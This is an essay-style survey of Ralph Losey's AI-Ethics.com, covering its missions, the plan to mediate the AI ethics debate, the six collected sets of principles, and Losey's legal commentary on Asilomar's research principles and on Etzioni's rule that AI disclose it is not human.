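# Ralph Losey's AI-Ethics.com and its survey of AI ethics principles

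## Ralph Losey, AI-Ethics.com and its aims

AI-Ethics.com is a website about the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. Ralph Losey, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, founded it about a decade ago with a group of mostly fellow lawyers. It contains AI ethics principles drafted by other people and organisations, Losey's comments on them, and a plan to bring the field's quarrelling experts together for mediated talks. *Ethics principles*, or an ethics code, here means a published list of legally non-binding norms for building or using AI. *Enforceable regulation* means rules that a court or public authority can apply, with a penalty or remedy when someone breaks them. Losey wants ethics principles to develop into enforceable regulation, and he believes the experts' quarrel is delaying this.

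### From electronic evidence to AI policy

Losey began practising law in 1980 and made his name in e-discovery, the finding and exchange of electronic documents as evidence in a lawsuit. A big case can turn up far more documents than lawyers can sensibly read. In predictive coding, lawyers label some of them as relevant or irrelevant, and machine-learning software uses those labels to rank the rest by likely relevance. In his résumé, Losey (2024) describes himself as the technology lawyer behind *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis*, the 2012 case in which a court first approved the technique for document review. Two years later, Foley's *Predictive Coding Becoming a Legal Footnote* (2014), a law firm's notice of an article by Losey's son Adam, described judges treating the once controversial method as the new norm. By 2021 Losey was supervising more than five hundred review projects a year at Jackson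 Lewis, an employment law firm with some nine hundred lawyers.

Losey came to AI ethics after years of using machine learning and watching it win acceptance in a conservative profession. American civil procedure is meant to produce just, speedy and inexpensive outcomes, but these goals conflict. In e-Discovery Team's *Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2017), Losey argued that predictive coding had eased the conflict because it gave both precision (few irrelevant documents among those found) and recall (few relevant ones missed). He hoped other areas of law could repeat this success wherever experienced people kept control of the machine. He was judging his own methods, but he had some outside support, having won an independently judged document review competition in 2013 as its only one-person team.

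Losey started the e-Discovery Team blog in 2006 to argue that e-discovery was too important and too technical for any one profession, and that lawyers, technologists and scientists had to work as a team. He later made nearly the same argument about AI. In *Common Ground and Lawyer Work* (2017), he presented the founders of AI-Ethics.com as lawyers who wanted to assist and listen, without taking the process away from the people who develop AI.

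In August 2023 Losey told his readers that he was trying to move his practice from e-discovery to AI policy. According to his 2024 résumé, he was advising companies on generative AI and serving as an arbitrator. He retired from legal practice and arbitration in March 2026. That July he returned as a guest on EDRM's *Illumination Zone* (2026), an e-discovery podcast, to discuss "Quantum Law", his proposal for how quantum computing and probability may change legal proof.

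### How old the site is

The site's starting date is unclear. Losey (2023), in *AI Ethics Website Updated*, put the launch in late 2016. But the oldest post that he lists on the site, a piece on Moravec's paradox (tasks that are hard for people are easy for robots, and vice versa), is dated 30 May 2017. He edited it on 31 October, two days after an article on the same subject went up on his blog, so even the May date may belong to an earlier text that he replaced. Losey first posted the core of the site, which consists of the collected principles, the account of the AI ethics debate and the call to begin work, between 15 and 19 August 2017, and he kept revising it into the autumn. Perhaps he registered the address or put up a first page in late 2016, but the project in its present shape dates from the summer of 2017.

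The next post on the list came more than five years later, on 29 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made AI policy a public subject. Losey rewrote the whole site over a weekend that August but kept its mission "essentially the same". Since then he has mostly used it to repost essays from his blog. In the latest available record of the home page, from August 2026, his three newest posts are all dated 28 May 2025. One of them, on an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, had been on the blog since 19 May. No later posts have turned up, and the 2026 biography on e-Discovery Team does not include AI-Ethics.com among his three primary law-related websites. Nearly everything of substance on the site therefore dates from either 2017 or the 2023 rewrite, and there are important differences between the two.

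### Three missions in a fixed order

Losey listed three missions in e-Discovery Team's *Six Sets of Draft Principles Are Now Listed at AI-Ethics.com* (2017):

1. Bring the opposing camps in the AI ethics debate into dialogue with each other.
2. Help governments and industry bodies to work out basic principles for regulation.
3. Teach people of every background why AI matters, and inspire them to care about it.

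The 2023 version makes the dialogue a "mediated" one and adds the public to those who need principles. Otherwise the list is unchanged.

Losey deliberately puts dialogue first, calling it the "threshold" mission, because he expects the other two goals to be much easier to reach once the experts have settled their conflict. In 2023 he relaxed this goal slightly, and would accept strong bridges between the camps if a full resolution proved impossible.

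This is hard to reconcile with his argument in August 2017 that work on rules should begin at once, whoever is right about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the specialised systems already in use raise legal problems in policing, elections, employment, transport and war. That argument seems correct, and it makes the threshold look optional. A rule about who pays when a driverless car hits someone doesn't depend on what machines may be able to do decades from now. Losey would presumably reply that the quarrel taints the whole field, as he put it in 2017, so that even modest proposals get caught up in it. Still, he did not wait for the debate to be settled, and was gathering other groups' draft principles within the same week that he described it.

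### The camps of 2017

Losey sorted the experts into two sides. On the "Pro-Caution" side he put Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who feared that superintelligent AI could do terrible harm without safeguards. He explained that they were worried about machines whose goals do not match human ones, even if those machines are neither conscious nor evil. He also described a softer version of the fear, in which benevolent machines look after people so well that people lose their skills, their privacy and eventually control over their own lives. On the "No-Fear" side he put Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Larry Page, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and most mainstream AI researchers, who thought such fears were groundless and likely to lead to needless regulation.

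He then refined this with labels from *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark. "Techno-Skeptics" think superintelligence will never come, or will come only in the remote future. "Digital Utopians" expect it this century and welcome it. Supporters of "Beneficial AI" expect it too but think a good outcome takes work. They are the people Losey calls Pro-Caution, and Tegmark is one of them.

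The finer labels complicate the plan to mediate, because the No-Fear side is two groups with little in common besides a dislike of alarm. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of people with machines around 2045. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Losey put on the same side, thought the real problem was that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world. A concession that satisfied Kurzweil might not matter to Domingos. Losey set this difference aside by calling the Techno-Skeptics a small number of experts.

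Losey made a stronger case when he looked for what the sides shared. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, dismissed talk of extinction but worried about autonomous weapons and AI's immediate economic effects. Domingos wanted politicians to look at the market power that AI was giving a few large companies. Losey saw common ground in such present-day harms. He also suspected, in *Common Ground and Lawyer Work*, that much of the business opposition to regulation was about who would regulate and which competitors would gain. He offered no evidence for this, but if he is right, a mediator's task is easier, because it is easier to bargain over who regulates, and on what terms, than over the future of intelligence.

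### The pause letter and the middle path

The dividing line had moved by the 2023 rewrite. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The pause was also meant to be verifiable, but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter gave no method for verifying it.

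In *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?*, Losey (2023) welcomed the attention the petition brought to AI ethics but declined to sign it. He wrote that he did not have enough information and that it was too early to stop language models. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, but for now he preferred to "err on the side of innovation".

In the new mission statement that August, Losey framed the debate around this demand. One side now wanted government-imposed laws, while the other thought industry self-regulation (limits that developers set and police themselves) was enough. Losey proposed a "balanced middle path" on which government and industry work together, with input from private citizens, and weigh dangers against opportunities. Its moderate temperament is appealing, but the position is thin because he does not say who should decide when government and industry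 disagree.

His description of the cautious side had also become less fair, which is a problem for a mediator. Losey now called "Pro-Caution" the "doomsday camp", said it wanted an immediate stop to the development of new generative AI, and asked whether research could really be "stopped entirely". The signatories had asked for less. They wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, only a step back from the race to ever-larger models. Losey had reprinted that passage on his blog in March.

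Losey also took a side in December 2023, when he posted an essay on AI-Ethics.com and used its title to warn readers against "false warnings of superintelligent AI". The site had declared in 2017 that it took no side on superintelligence. Still, he had not simply joined the No-Fear camp. In *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI*, Losey (2025) approvingly relayed the Anthropic chief's warning that people must soon learn to see inside systems that nobody fully understands. A commentator's views may change, but Losey's changes were a problem because he was also offering to convene the parties.

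### A dispute without a judge

Losey's case against debate draws on his background as a lawyer. In 2023 he wrote that people in an argument listen to the other side only to find something to strike down. Courts can tolerate this because a fair and disinterested judge hears both sides and then rules. AI ethics has no such judge, only public opinion and the threat of regulation, so the argument can continue indefinitely. By contrast, predictive coding, which was part of Losey's own career, was contested until courts began to approve it.

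Losey's main example was an exchange between Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk in July 2017. In a live video, Zuckerberg called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, and neither man said anything that could have persuaded the other.

Losey wanted dialogue in its place, meaning a mediated, confidential conversation that aims at understanding and has no winner. He cited as models the physicist David Bohm, the philosopher Martin Buber, and The Sedona Conference, a legal research body, though he did little more than mention Bohm and Buber. He was a member of Sedona and a lecturer there from 2006 to 2016, and he told readers of e-Discovery Team that its early use of dialogue in legal education first attracted him to it. He had also been a certified mediator of computer law disputes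 since 1991.

Under the 2017 plan, leaders of both camps would meet at a conference closed to the press and split into dozens of breakout sessions, each with professional mediators and dialogue specialists. Working groups would then write papers on principles, and later on model standards and rules. They would give their reasons, include any dissents and invite public comment. Losey wanted to hold the first event near the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, on a non-profit basis, and asked for volunteers and money. In *2017 UN Conference on AI Ethics in Geneva* (2017), he described that year's three-day United Nations summit as much larger than anything his group had in mind.

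He never announced a date, and the conference most likely never took place. A blog post of 24 September 2017 offering to host it is now password-protected. The introduction to *Draft Principles*, which Losey updated in or after 2023, still refers to the "initial" conference as a future event. His 2024 résumé does not mention such a meeting, and the index of his writings on e-Discovery Team, which runs to January 2026, lists no title about one.

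Losey explained in 2023 that he had mediators and judges lined up, but the disputing parties were missing and neither side seemed ready to engage. People who refuse to settle a lawsuit face a trial, and that prospect is much of what brings them to mediation. Losey proposed mediation because no court could decide the dispute over AI ethics, but that is also a reason to expect that nobody will come. He seems to have sensed this, because he went on to suggest that governments, above all the European Union, were now forcing the issue and that the parties might at last be willing to talk. But a company that expects regulation has much more reason to talk to the regulator than to meet its critics in Florida. Researchers did meet in 2017 at the Asilomar conference, which produced the best-known of the collected principles, but they were invited by the Future of Life Institute, which already had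 standing in the field.

Losey's plan contained a conflict that the parties would have faced had they come. He wanted the leaders to speak in confidence, without the press. But he also promised events open to everyone from every country, and wrote in 2023 that AI affects everybody and should not be left to closed groups of "oligarchs and power brokers". A private meeting of technology leaders is uncomfortably close to what he was warning against. His answer was "controlled transparency, with reasoned disclosure", but he didn't say who would control the disclosure or what the public could do if it thought too little had been disclosed.

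The working-group papers in the 2017 plan would have been a partial answer, because outsiders could have read the reasons and dissents and objected to them, though they still could not have seen what the participants gave up to reach agreement. This matters little in an ordinary mediation, where a confidential settlement binds only the people who sign it, but Losey hoped his talks would produce rules for people who had not taken part.

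## The six sets of principles and how they compare

Losey expected any conference on AI ethics to start from principles that other people had already drafted, so he gathered them on an AI Ethics page called *Draft Principles*. The page begins with the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction in the 1940s. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two. Losey admired Asimov but thought AI ethics needed much more. The 2017 version of the page then lists six sets of proposals, which contain 51 principles in total. Losey posted the page in August and added the fifth set in September and the sixth in October.

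### The authors and their readers

The 23 Asilomar AI Principles are by far the longest set. They came out of the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, where AI researchers from universities and companies met experts in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. Five principles concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern longer-term issues such as systems that improve or copy themselves. This is the only one of the six sets on the page that mentions superintelligence, and so the only one that reflects the quarrel Losey wanted to mediate.

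The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a very large professional body, supplied four principles: human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. Losey printed only these headings, though the IEEE wrote more. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) quotes a later version in which the IEEE recommended that AI always remain subordinate to human judgment and control. Losey wrote that he looked forward to more from the IEEE, but he did not add any, even when he rewrote the site in 2023.

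Losey introduced the Conference Toward AI Network Society through its leader, the law professor Susumu Hirano, without mentioning that it was a panel of expert advisers to a Japanese ministry. The eight principles he listed match the wording of the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In April 2016, The Japan Times (2016) reported that the government would take eight principles to a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu. By 28 July 2017, the panel had nine principles, according to the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), so Losey's list was already out of date when he posted it. Tsuchiya (2018) described the resulting draft as guidelines for AI developers. It differs from the other sets in its focus on AI systems connected in networks and on the choices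 that developers should leave to users.

The US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, published seven principles on 12 January 2017. It addressed them to institutions that use algorithms to make decisions about people, the builders of those algorithms, and policymakers, who should hold such institutions to the standards that would apply if people made the decisions. The principles cover more than bias, although Losey described them as limited to it. Under the second, anyone adversely affected by an algorithm should have a way to question the decision and seek redress, whether or not bias was the cause.

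Oren Etzioni announced three rules in the New York Times on 1 September 2017. An AI system must obey the laws that apply to its human operator, must disclose that it is not human, and must not keep or share confidential information without the source's approval. Etzioni credited Asimov as his inspiration. Losey saw no similarity, though both men wrote their rules as commands to the machine. Etzioni's rules are the closest in the collection to the text of a statute, and Losey wanted the disclosure rule adopted immediately.

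Nicolas Economou, who wrote the sixth set, ran H5, a company that searches documents for lawsuits. His six principles appeared in an American Bar Association publication on 3 October 2017, with explanations drawn from e-discovery. He alone asked that operators of AI systems be competent. The ACM's council wanted institutions to test their models, but Economou went further and wanted ordinary citizens to be able to judge whether a system works. He later wrote Bloomberg Law's *Four Principles for the Trustworthy Adoption of AI in Legal Systems* with a former general counsel of the IEEE.

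### The ninety per cent rule

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes in unusual detail how the Asilomar principles were drafted. The organisers collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, which produced new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees about every version and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported. e-Discovery Team called the result the most complete set of AI ethics developed to date.

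A threshold that high lets slightly more than a tenth of the attendees block a principle, and the easiest way to win enough support is to leave out whatever people disagree about. Principle 18, for instance, is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided, but it does not commit anyone to stop building them. The figure also doesn't show the reservations of people who agreed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, agreed with the one against assuming upper limits on future AI, but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon.

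In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the conference was open by invitation only and let AI developers set the terms of the public debate. They compare it with a 1975 meeting at the same place, where some 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, worked out how to lift a voluntary moratorium on genetic engineering. A more varied group reviewed that model 25 years later and concluded that it no longer suited the field, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had undermined the scientists' claim to govern themselves. Both conditions held for AI in 2017. Blue and Hogan are hostile to the institute's whole outlook, but this objection does not depend on that. The vote is good evidence of what the institute's guests found acceptable, and much weaker evidence of agreement among AI researchers, let alone the public.

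### The sets side by side

Losey reproduced the lists one after another and commented on some of them, but he did not compare them point by point, so the judgements in the following table are not his. They apply to the texts as he printed them. The numbers in brackets are the principle numbers.

| Set | Transparency | Accountability | Human control | Redress | Party addressed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
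| Asilomar | Causes of harm can be found (7); explanations in court (8) | Designers and builders share moral responsibility (9) | People choose what to delegate (16) | None | Mainly researchers and developers | None |
| IEEE | Heading only | Heading only | None | None | Not stated | None |
| Japan | Behaviour can be explained and verified (1) | Developers answer to users and others (8) | People can control the system (3) | None | Developers | None |
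| ACM | Explanations (4), data sources (5), records (6) | Institutions answer for their algorithms (3) | None | Ways to question decisions and seek redress (2) | Institutions, builders, regulators | Regulators to "encourage" redress |
| Etzioni | AI discloses that it is not human (2) | Operator's laws apply to the AI (1) | None | Only through existing law | The AI system | Existing law |
| Economou | Causes can be traced, including operators' choices (2) | Makers and operators (3) | Public dialogue on what to delegate (6) | Courts can take corrective action (3) | Makers and operators | Courts' existing powers (3) |

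All six sets address transparency and accountability, but their authors meant different things by these words. Etzioni wanted people to be told when they are dealing with a machine. Economou wanted to be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, including what the machine's operators did. Zeng and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a larger collection, where some authors want transparency to check that a system is fair and others want it to keep the system safe and controllable. They credit the Asilomar drafters with separating these two aims, in principles 7 and 8.

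The last column is nearly empty, and its few entries are borrowed from existing law. In *Principles for AI*, a sourcebook of sets of AI principles, Clarke (2019) observes that these documents impose no actual obligations and that nobody can enforce them. He thinks any influence they have comes from companies' fear of public anger.

### A wrong risk score

Suppose a computer program rates a defendant as dangerous, and a judge orders detention before trial. The score is wrong because a clerk put another person's violent conviction in the file. Courts do rely on such software, and *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) cites a program for predicting reoffending in American courts that was biased against Black people. Such errors are hard to notice because a defendant in jail cannot disprove the prediction by staying out of trouble. The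 Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age* quotes researchers who call an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face".

Asilomar principle 8 comes close to covering this case. It requires an autonomous system with any involvement in a judicial decision to provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A vendor might reply that a program which only advises a judge is not autonomous, though "any involvement" suggests a broad reading. The bigger weakness is that the explanation goes to an authority and not necessarily to the defendant. Principle 7 would help afterwards, since it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm, but none of the 23 principles gives the defendant a new hearing. Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty, but the same judge would probably decide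 what is reasonable. Principle 12 gives people the right to manage their own data, but Blue and Hogan note that this covers the data people generate and not the data others collect about them. It therefore would not cover the mistaken conviction.

The ACM council's principles offer the defendant more. The third makes the court, as the institution using the algorithm, responsible for the decision even if nobody can explain in detail how the program reached it. The second asks regulators to encourage ways for the defendant to question the score and get redress, and the fourth encourages the court to explain both the general procedure and the specific decision. The sixth calls for records that might let an auditor find the wrong conviction. But encouraging is weaker than requiring, and it is unclear which regulator could encourage a court. The council also left open whether redress means release,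 a corrected file or money. The fifth principle accepts that trade secrets can justify restricting access to the training data to authorised people, who may not include the defence.

Economou's second principle, transparency, fits the facts best. He defined it as the ability to trace cause and effect through both the algorithm and the choices of the people operating it. A clerk made the error in this case, so an investigation of the program alone would miss it. His third principle assigns responsibility to manufacturers and operators, but he expected courts to enforce it by correcting or punishing parties who deliberately use AI to defeat the search for the truth. In this case the court is the operator, and nobody meant any harm.

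The remaining sets would help the defendant less. The Japanese panel asked developers to make a system's behaviour explainable and verifiable, but the program may have behaved exactly as designed, and the panel asked nothing of the court. Developers would be accountable to "stakeholders such as users", and the user here is the judge. Etzioni's first rule would apply any law that binds the program's operator, but if the operator is the judge, United States law provides immunity from damages for judicial acts. His disclosure rule would not help because everyone in court already knows that the score comes from a machine, and his confidentiality rule might even make it harder for the defence to see the records behind the score. A lawyer could cite the IEEE's headings "responsibility" and "transparency" but could not derive any particular duty from them.

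A defence lawyer would do best to combine Economou's tracing, which could find the error, with the ACM's redress, which could lead to a correction. Nobody in the collection proposed that the court set a disputed score aside while someone checks it, or that the check have a time limit. For a person already in jail, that omission may matter more than any other.

### What the survey leaves out

Losey never explained how he selected the six sets. He came closest in September 2017, when he wrote that the site monitored "all groups" drafting principles and asked readers to tell him about any he had missed. Three weeks later he told readers of e-Discovery Team that Economou's set had come to his attention that week. This is normal for a blog, but readers cannot infer much about the field from which sets are missing from the survey.

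Losey could have avoided some of the gaps even in 2017. Microsoft's chief executive and the Partnership on AI had both published principles in 2016, and Zeng and colleagues include both sets. Losey did not reproduce any company's own principles, which is a strange omission on a site concerned with whether industry can regulate itself.

Losey pointed readers to two European Parliament initiatives in a single line but reproduced neither text, although both cover more principles than Asilomar or the ACM's statement. In his sourcebook, Clarke scored 22 documents by how many of 50 principles they reflect at least modestly, having consolidated the principles from these and other texts. Asilomar scored 11 and the ACM's statement 5, while the Parliament's recommendations on civil law rules for robotics scored 16 and a position paper from the Greens' digital working group scored 17. The Greens' paper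 would have suited a lawyer's collection, because the group wanted legal responsibility to rest with a person and asked lawmakers to consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and compulsory insurance. Clarke's scores measure breadth rather than usefulness, however, and Asimov's laws also scored 5 even though they would do far less for the defendant than the ACM's principles.

Zeng and colleagues later surveyed the field more systematically. They gathered 27 proposals by 2018, of which 13 came from academic and non-profit bodies, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. They left out technical standards and traditional principles for robots. They chose keywords for ten topics, used software to add words with similar meanings, and checked which topics each proposal mentioned. Only one proposal covered all ten. Five of Losey's six sets are in their collection. Economou's is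 not listed under his name, although the collection includes principles from the Future Society, a group he worked with. Unlike Losey's, their method is open to inspection, but it is crude because a single use of the word "transparency" in a proposal counts as coverage, no matter how little its writers meant by it.

In 2020 Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard analysed 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes, including human control, professional responsibility, privacy and non-discrimination. Papademas and colleagues (2025) compare ten such reviews, which cover between 6 documents, the same number as Losey's sample, and 200. The reviews overlap and many of the documents borrow from one another, so their similar findings are not ten independent confirmations. Still, they show that Losey's sample was unusual. Fairness is among the principles that recur most often, and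 one review found accountability, fairness and privacy together in about 80% of 22 guidelines, but only the ACM's set, of Losey's six, deals directly with discrimination.

The current page still mentions proposals from "six different groups or individuals" but now contains only five sets, with 45 principles in total. Economou's set, the only one written for lawyers, is missing, though its text survives in the 2017 version of the page and on Losey's blog. Losey, himself a lawyer, gave no reason for the omission, which may have been an accident of editing. His remark that "we also believe in the power of dialogue", written to agree with Economou, now ends the passage on Etzioni, where the "also" no longer makes sense.

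### The OECD's principles in 2024

The current page refers readers to the blog for newer principles. The blog gives its fullest treatment to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mainly rich countries, which issued them in 2019 and amended them in 2024. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed them, which gives them a political standing that none of the six sets had. Losey (2024) explained them in an October blog post and reposted it on AI-Ethics.com five days later.

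Losey himself turned five broad principles into tasks for a company's board of directors. Under accountability, for example, he advised boards to name the people responsible for an AI system, keep records of its training data and decisions, and assess its risks periodically. Under safety, he wanted a plan for halting a system that misbehaves. He had not done this for the 2017 sets, and the tasks make the principles much easier to act on. He also listed the five principles' weaknesses, including no penalty for non-compliance, unclear responsibility in complex systems and too little detail on bias.

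Losey's advice on courts is less satisfying. He wrote that decisions about loans, hiring and judicial sentencing "should never be autonomous" and that the software should only recommend, with a person in charge. That would not have helped the defendant with the wrong score, because the judge was already in charge and trusted a bad recommendation. Human oversight is a safeguard only if the person has the time, information and willingness to reject the software's recommendation.

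The post also covers only half of the OECD's text. In a paper for its ministers, the OECD (2024) counted ten principles, five of which are recommendations to governments. Losey left out those five, although the second of his three missions was to help governments work out basic principles for regulation.

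## Losey's legal reading of the principles

Losey gave his closest legal attention to two of the six sets. He discussed each of the first five Asilomar principles, which concern research, and made proposals on two of Etzioni's three rules. He started with research because he thought it the most urgent subject. Hundreds or even thousands of groups were already building AI, so guidelines for them were late, while there was still a little time to prepare for future products. He posted his commentary, *Research Principles* (2017), that August and completed it in November. In 2023 he added an introduction calling the Asilomar text "a bit dated" because its drafters had not anticipated generative AI, but he left most of the commentary unchanged.

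### The five research principles

Under the first Asilomar principle, researchers should aim "to create not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Losey liked the idea but called the sentence a "double-negative English language mishmash that only an engineer could love". He rewrote the goal as "the creation of beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence". This reads better because the aim comes first, but he only swapped the two halves. He kept both the "not" and the "undirected" that annoyed him, and he didn't explain what undirected intelligence is.

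Losey took "undirected intelligence" in the first Asilomar principle to mean intelligence built with no helpful purpose, and concluded that creating it is unethical. His reading goes further than the text, which sets a goal but doesn't prohibit anything. A regulator who enforced it could threaten a good deal of basic science, since a team studying why neural networks learn may have no application in mind.

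The word "beneficial" is just as hard to apply. Losey asked whether research on autonomous weapons could count as beneficial, given that robots might be destroyed in place of soldiers and might fight more ethically. He quoted the lawyer Matt Scherer, who expected such weapons to react faster than people and to blur the rules on whether a soldier, a commander or a state answers for a decision. Losey concluded that AI weapons need regulation, as nuclear weapons do, but he never said whether the first principle permits research on them.

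The second principle is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including questions of law and ethics as well as computer science. Losey thought this principle should be "every lawyer's favorite" and saw it as a recognition that ethical work costs money. However, the principle does not specify how much funding is needed or who should provide it, and Losey did not suggest an answer to either question. He was most troubled by the sample research question about which values AI should have, which he thought was easy to answer in a dictatorship but very hard in a diverse democracy.

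The third principle calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. Losey argued that this presupposes some government regulation, since regulators must have a legitimate role before anyone can have an exchange with them. He is right that the drafters accepted a role for government. But policy-makers also fund research and buy its products, and they could listen to researchers and then decide not to regulate, so a company that signed the Asilomar principles did not consent to regulation by signing. Losey also read the principle as a warning to officials who legislate before they understand the subject. He told researchers that an adversarial relationship would double or triple the cost of compliance, though he gave no source for the figure.

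Losey thought the fourth principle, a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency", raised a conflict between open-source software and companies' trade secrets. The wording is milder than that, since it covers transparency among researchers and developers, who could share safety findings with one another without publishing their code. But he correctly predicted that the tension would grow as several groups approached a breakthrough. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's architecture and training methods, partly for competitive reasons. In his revision that August, Losey still listed OpenAI as an example of openness.

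The fifth principle asks teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety as they race each other. Losey warned that a group that got this wrong would face "mass liability", and that the loss of public trust alone could destroy most companies. Surprisingly for a lawyer, he did not mention antitrust law, even though the principle asks competitors to coordinate. Companies can probably share methods for testing models without much legal risk, but an agreement to delay their products would be much riskier, even if safety were the reason. Liability also deters companies only if injured people can win their cases, and Losey was too confident about that, as his comments on Etzioni's first rule show.

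### Rule 1 and the limits of a good search

One of the research questions under the second principle is how to make legal systems "more fair and efficient". Losey answered with predictive coding, which he credited with easing the conflict among the aims of civil procedure. Those aims come from Rule 1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in United States federal courts. Serhan (2017), an article on predictive coding, describes them as a trade-off between justice and efficiency. Losey matched "just" with recall, and "speedy" and "inexpensive" with precision.

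Recall is the number of relevant documents found divided by the number of relevant documents that exist. Precision is the number of relevant documents found divided by the number of all documents that the search returned. Suppose a company holds 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are relevant to a lawsuit. Software ranks them all, and lawyers read everything above a cut-off:

| Search | Documents read | Relevant ones found | Recall | Precision |
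|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 4,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 45% |
| High cut-off | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 75% |
| Better software, high cut-off | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 90% |

With the same software, the lawyers can find 300 more relevant documents only by reading 2,000 more. Better software finds those 300 without extra reading, which is what Losey meant by a technical solution to competing goals. It eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it, because someone must still choose the cut-off. Losey makes this point in his 2013 law review article, *Predictive Coding and the Proportionality Doctrine*. Lawyers commonly read whatever the software rated at least 50% likely to be relevant, but he thought the right percentage varied by case, depending partly on how much the lawsuit was worth.

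Recall is also much harder to check than precision. Lawyers can calculate precision from the documents they have, but for recall they have to estimate how many relevant documents they missed, usually by sampling the rejected ones. In one case that e-Discovery Team analysed, Losey could calculate that precision was 65% but could only guess at recall. Errors in recall, which stands for justice in the analogy, are therefore easier to miss.

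Even within a lawsuit, recall is a narrow measure of justice, because a party can have every document it needs and still lose unfairly. Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so a search with 95% recall may still miss the one email that would have decided the case. In 2013 Losey partly addressed this by stressing that ranking should put the most important documents first.

The analogy breaks down outside the courtroom. Losey raised predictive policing himself, and asked whether it would be fair to patrol only high-crime areas, even if that was efficient. He rejected racial profiling and wanted legal and ethical regulation of the software. Yet he offered predictive coding as a model for other areas of law. In document review, an experienced lawyer can say whether a document is relevant, and a mistake usually wastes a few minutes of reading. Police software learns from recorded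 crime, which depends partly on where the police already patrol. It could identify the sites of 90% of recorded burglaries, with few false alarms, and still expose one neighbourhood to nearly all the searches. Much of the dispute about fair policing concerns how a policy divides its burdens among people, which recall and precision do not measure.

### The duty to disclose

Etzioni's second rule is that "An A.I. system must clearly disclose that it is not human". In *New Draft Principles of AI Ethics Proposed by the Allen Institute*, a September 2017 e-Discovery Team post, Losey proposed deleting the word "system" as "not adding much" and adopting the rule immediately. He wanted a law if social media companies would not adopt it voluntarily.

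Losey was thinking of the 2016 American election. He quoted Samuel Woolley and Douglas Guilbeault, who had found that automated accounts reached "positions of measurable influence" in political discussion on Twitter. This is evidence that bots were prominent in the discussion, but it doesn't show that they changed the result, so Losey went too far when he wrote of an election "hijacked by secret AIs". Their research better supports his case for not relying on the companies, whose representatives told Woolley and Guilbeault they feared that warning users about bots would drive the users away.

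Losey's deletion of "system" from Etzioni's second rule is poor drafting. He left "A.I. system" in the first and third rules, and courts tend to assume that different terms in the same text mean different things. "System" can also cover the account, name and profile picture around a piece of software, which account for much of the deception. Because a court cannot fine a program, it would have been more useful to specify who must make the disclosure.

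Two later laws do specify who is responsible. California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, applies to people who use bots online. They may not mislead someone in California about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive that person about a message's content and so sell something or influence a vote. They are not liable if they clearly disclose that it is a bot. The law imposes no duty on the platforms.

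Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is much broader and applies to providers, the companies or bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Some law enforcement systems are also exempt. Lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 but kept the August date for disclosure, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, also gave providers of older content generators until 2 December 2026 to meet a related duty to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,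 according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

Etzioni's example was Jill Watson, a program that Professor Ashok Goel ran as a teaching assistant in his online course on artificial intelligence at Georgia Tech. Students took Watson for a person. Goel replied that the experiment had tested whether students could tell the program from human assistants on a limited task, that a university ethics board had approved it, and that the students reacted well when they learned the truth. Losey was unimpressed and called them "student guinea pigs".

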